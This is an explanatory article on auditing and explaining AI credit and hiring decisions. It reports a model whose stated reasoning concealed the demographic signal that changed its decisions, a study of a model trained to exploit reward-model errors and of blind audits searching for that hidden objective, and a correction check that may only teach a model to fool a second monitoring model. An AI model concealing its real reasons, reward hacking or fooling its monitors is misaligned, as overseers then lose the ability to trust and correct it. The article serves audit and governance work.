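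In an example from Tatsat and Shater, a question about the capital of France activates a model's features for the French flag, the Eiffel Tower and wine. The wine feature is presumably not why the model answers "Paris". An active gender feature could matter just as little to a loan decision. This uncertainty is acceptable in a monitoring system, where an alarm only prompts someone to investigate.

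### Whether a stated reason was used

The models in the hiring study could also write out their reasoning. Where interview rates clearly differed between groups, Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for keywords and had another model review them, but found none that mentioned race or gender. They then took 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model trained to reason before answering, had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning never acknowledged the signal. The stated reasons for those decisions were therefore incomplete at best, and the researchers could establish this without looking inside the model.

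It is harder to confirm that a model used a reason in the way it described. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports an attempt with models that received a hint attributed to an authority. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint, but this doesn't establish that the hint acted on the answer as described. To find where it acted, the researchers copied activity from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how much of the original answer returned:

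Recovery = (patched margin − hinted margin) / (clean margin − hinted margin)

A margin is the raw score of the correct answer minus the raw score of the hinted answer. If the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with the hint and 1 after patching, then patching restores 3 of the 6 points lost, a recovery of 0.5. The researchers ran seven such tests, each more specific than the last, and found no small, stable place to intervene. They accept that their methods may have been too limited. Until someone finds such a place, readers can use the written reasoning to notice the hint but can't treat it as a verified account of what the hint did.

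A lender can test a reason more easily if the reason is a recorded fact, because the lender can change that fact and rerun the model. It can't do this with a phrase like "unstable finances" from a language model's explanation, because no entry in the application corresponds to the phrase. The lender would first have to work out which facts about the customer's account the phrase stands for.

### Reason codes from inputs alone

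In lending, methods that examine only inputs and scores are an alternative to component analysis. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed one for adverse action notices, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related facts into factors such as credit history and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and the notice gives those with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

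The reasons for the refusal depend on which approved applicant the lender uses for comparison. The table adds a second approved applicant, who earns 50,000, has lived at their address for one year, has missed two payments and has the same postcode as the refused applicant. This applicant scores 1.1.

| Factor | Share of the gap to the original approved applicant | Share of the gap to the higher earner |
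|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Years at address | 0.4 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0.3 | 0 |
| Income | 0 | 1.1 |

Two explanations of the same decision can name different main reasons and both be correct, because each compares the person with a different group. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found this effect in simulated credit records. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. Her delinquency was the main reason for her low score when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, but her use of credit was the main reason when she was compared with people who had passed despite similar delinquencies.

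Shanklin and colleagues used the Wells Fargo method as the test case for their November 2026 study of conflicting faithfulness criteria. They argue that the lender should choose a reference close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of Regulation B's example methods uses people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo illustration used a much more favourable profile. Neither approved applicant in the table is ideal by this reasoning, because both passed comfortably.

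Facts that matter only in combination pose a harder problem. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each fact, so a notice that gives two reasons will list the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If that figure was a mistake, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

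Ranking facts by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. In the earlier network, where missed payments and high debts were each enough for a refusal, this method would give neither fact any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons matter, and that the lender has to justify its choice by the notice's purpose. In their example, the lender could avoid most of the difficulty by listing all four facts, which the official comments allow.

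Two analysts who never look inside a model can disagree about which of several true facts to put first, but an applicant can check every fact on either analyst's list. Analysts who study a model's components can also disagree about what the components are.

Sudjianto and Burakov add a measure of how much one fact about an applicant changes the estimated chance of default when the lender already knows everything else in the record. Suppose people with otherwise identical records default 10% of the time, and this applicant's card debts raise the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. This could help a lender justify counting card debts, but it doesn't establish the reason for a refusal, because the model may have given the debts more or less weight than they deserve.

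Examining the components of a network with four named inputs adds almost nothing to the letter. It adds more when one input carries several meanings, as the colleges did, or when the inputs are hundreds of transactions and nobody knows which patterns to test. If a component combines two facts, the lender can also learn which combination to test, but still has to test it.

### Whether the general logic is as documented

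A supervisor has more use for internal evidence, because technical documentation has to be right about people who haven't applied yet. Suppose the lender's file states that every extra 10,000 of income adds 0.5 to the score. Tests on typical applicants would confirm this. But neuron A replaces a negative total with zero, so the rule fails whenever:

0.5 × income + 0.4 × years at address < 0.6

For someone who has just moved, that means an income below 12,000. The lender's past customers might include very few such people, so a tester could easily miss them, but the weights give the exact boundary.

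Nobody can identify the boundaries between stages in a large network like this by inspecting its weights. An analyst would have to replace each stage's value across a representative set of cases, with extra cases from small groups and near the cut-off, and report where the results differ from the documentation. She should also report whether other defensible analyses support the same description, for example by using the filability criterion.

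A report may look finished but contain little of this evidence, as a software package called Glassbox illustrates. It drafts an Annex IV file and grades a model's circuit from A to D. Its developers acknowledge that no EU body has endorsed the thresholds. A circuit needs a score of at least 0.65 for a B, but in the package's credit example GPT-2 small gets a B with 0.61. That example is a single sentence about an applicant with a credit score of 620, which the model completes with "approved" or "denied". The grade only presents the results, so a supervisor should ask for the experiments behind it.

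### Whether a mechanism is absent

*Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) examines seven governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and a Californian law, and argues that such instruments now presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. It accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower matters such as demographic bias. The hiring study supports this only for realistic tests, because simple ones would have found no bias in the models.

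In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward model, the automated system that rates answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find it.

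Access evidently helped, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so their success doesn't show how much component evidence contributed. The fourth team's result matters more for a claim that a model lacks something, because that team would have been wrong if it had certified that the model had no hidden objective.

How reliable a clean report is depends on how often the audit misses a forbidden mechanism. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models contain such a mechanism, and an audit detects 90% of them and never raises a false alarm. It gives clean reports to the 900 models without the mechanism and to 10 that have it, so about 1.1% of its clean reports are wrong. If it detects only half, 50 of its 950 clean reports are wrong, or 5.3%.

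In practice, auditors can measure a detection rate only on mechanisms that someone planted, and these may be easier to find than the ones that arise in ordinary training. If a search finds nothing in a model, an auditor can responsibly report only that result and the search's success rate on planted mechanisms. That might justify less frequent inspections, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism is absent.

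### Eight requirements for an audit

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, argues that audits of a model's internals must satisfy eight requirements. Under these requirements, domain experts, such as doctors or lenders, define the safety properties that matter, and technical auditors find and validate the relevant circuits. The audit must then translate the findings into explanations, estimate how much those explanations cover, and verify that any correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

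According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight. They cannot yet locate circuits automatically at scale, or translate them faithfully into a field's own concepts while measuring how much the translation covers. The second failure is more serious for a lender, because an explanation that mentions missed payments may be true and still account for only a small part of a loan refusal. Without a coverage figure, neither the lender nor the applicant would know.

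In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) also describe translating findings for practitioners as a critical bottleneck. For example, a finding that two layers interact doesn't help a radiologist who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs. They want researchers to state who can act on a finding and how, and then show that the action works better than simpler alternatives.

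Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a way to measure how good a translation is. Experts would review decisions that contain known errors, and researchers would count how many errors the experts catch with the explanation, with no explanation, and with the model's own account. This test would suit legal accountability well, because a person who contests a decision is also looking for an error. The proposal is a research agenda and has no results yet.

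The agenda also includes a sensible way to test a component's label. If a component might represent either a patient's age or risk in general, the auditor tests it on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. A lender could test a component labelled "repayment risk" in the same way, using people who have missed payments but live in favourable postcodes and people who have not missed payments but live in unfavourable ones.

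The planned check on corrections is less convincing. In one example, a doctor says that hair colour should not affect recommendations for surgery. The system adjusts the medical model until a second model, which reads its activity, outputs "No" when asked whether hair colour matters. It then checks the correction by asking the second model again. The adjustment may only have trained the medical model to produce activity that the second model reads as "No". Changing the hair colour in patients' notes and comparing the recommendations would be a much better test.

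### A file for the refused loan

The lender can now sort its findings by who should receive them.

| Reader | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | "Our system counted three missed payments against you. With one missed payment and no other changes, you would have got the loan." | A rerun with one missed payment gives a score of 0.6. |
| The supervisor | "In this version of the network, income and years at the address affect the score only through neuron A. If an applicant has just moved, income below 12,000 makes no difference." | The stored weights, and tests with neuron A fixed at its average. |
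| Nobody | "The network has no component for ethnicity, so ethnicity cannot have affected the decision." | The labels an analyst gave to two neurons. |

The applicant's claim holds no matter which approved customer the lender uses for comparison, and she can check the number of missed payments against her own records. The supervisor's claim leaves out the name "income stability", which the tests did not support.

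The lender should not make the last claim to anyone, because the postcode values in neuron B may be a proxy for ethnicity and can decide an application. If the applicant had missed two payments, the lender would still have refused the loan, but someone with the same record and the approved applicant's postcode would have scored 0.3 and got it.
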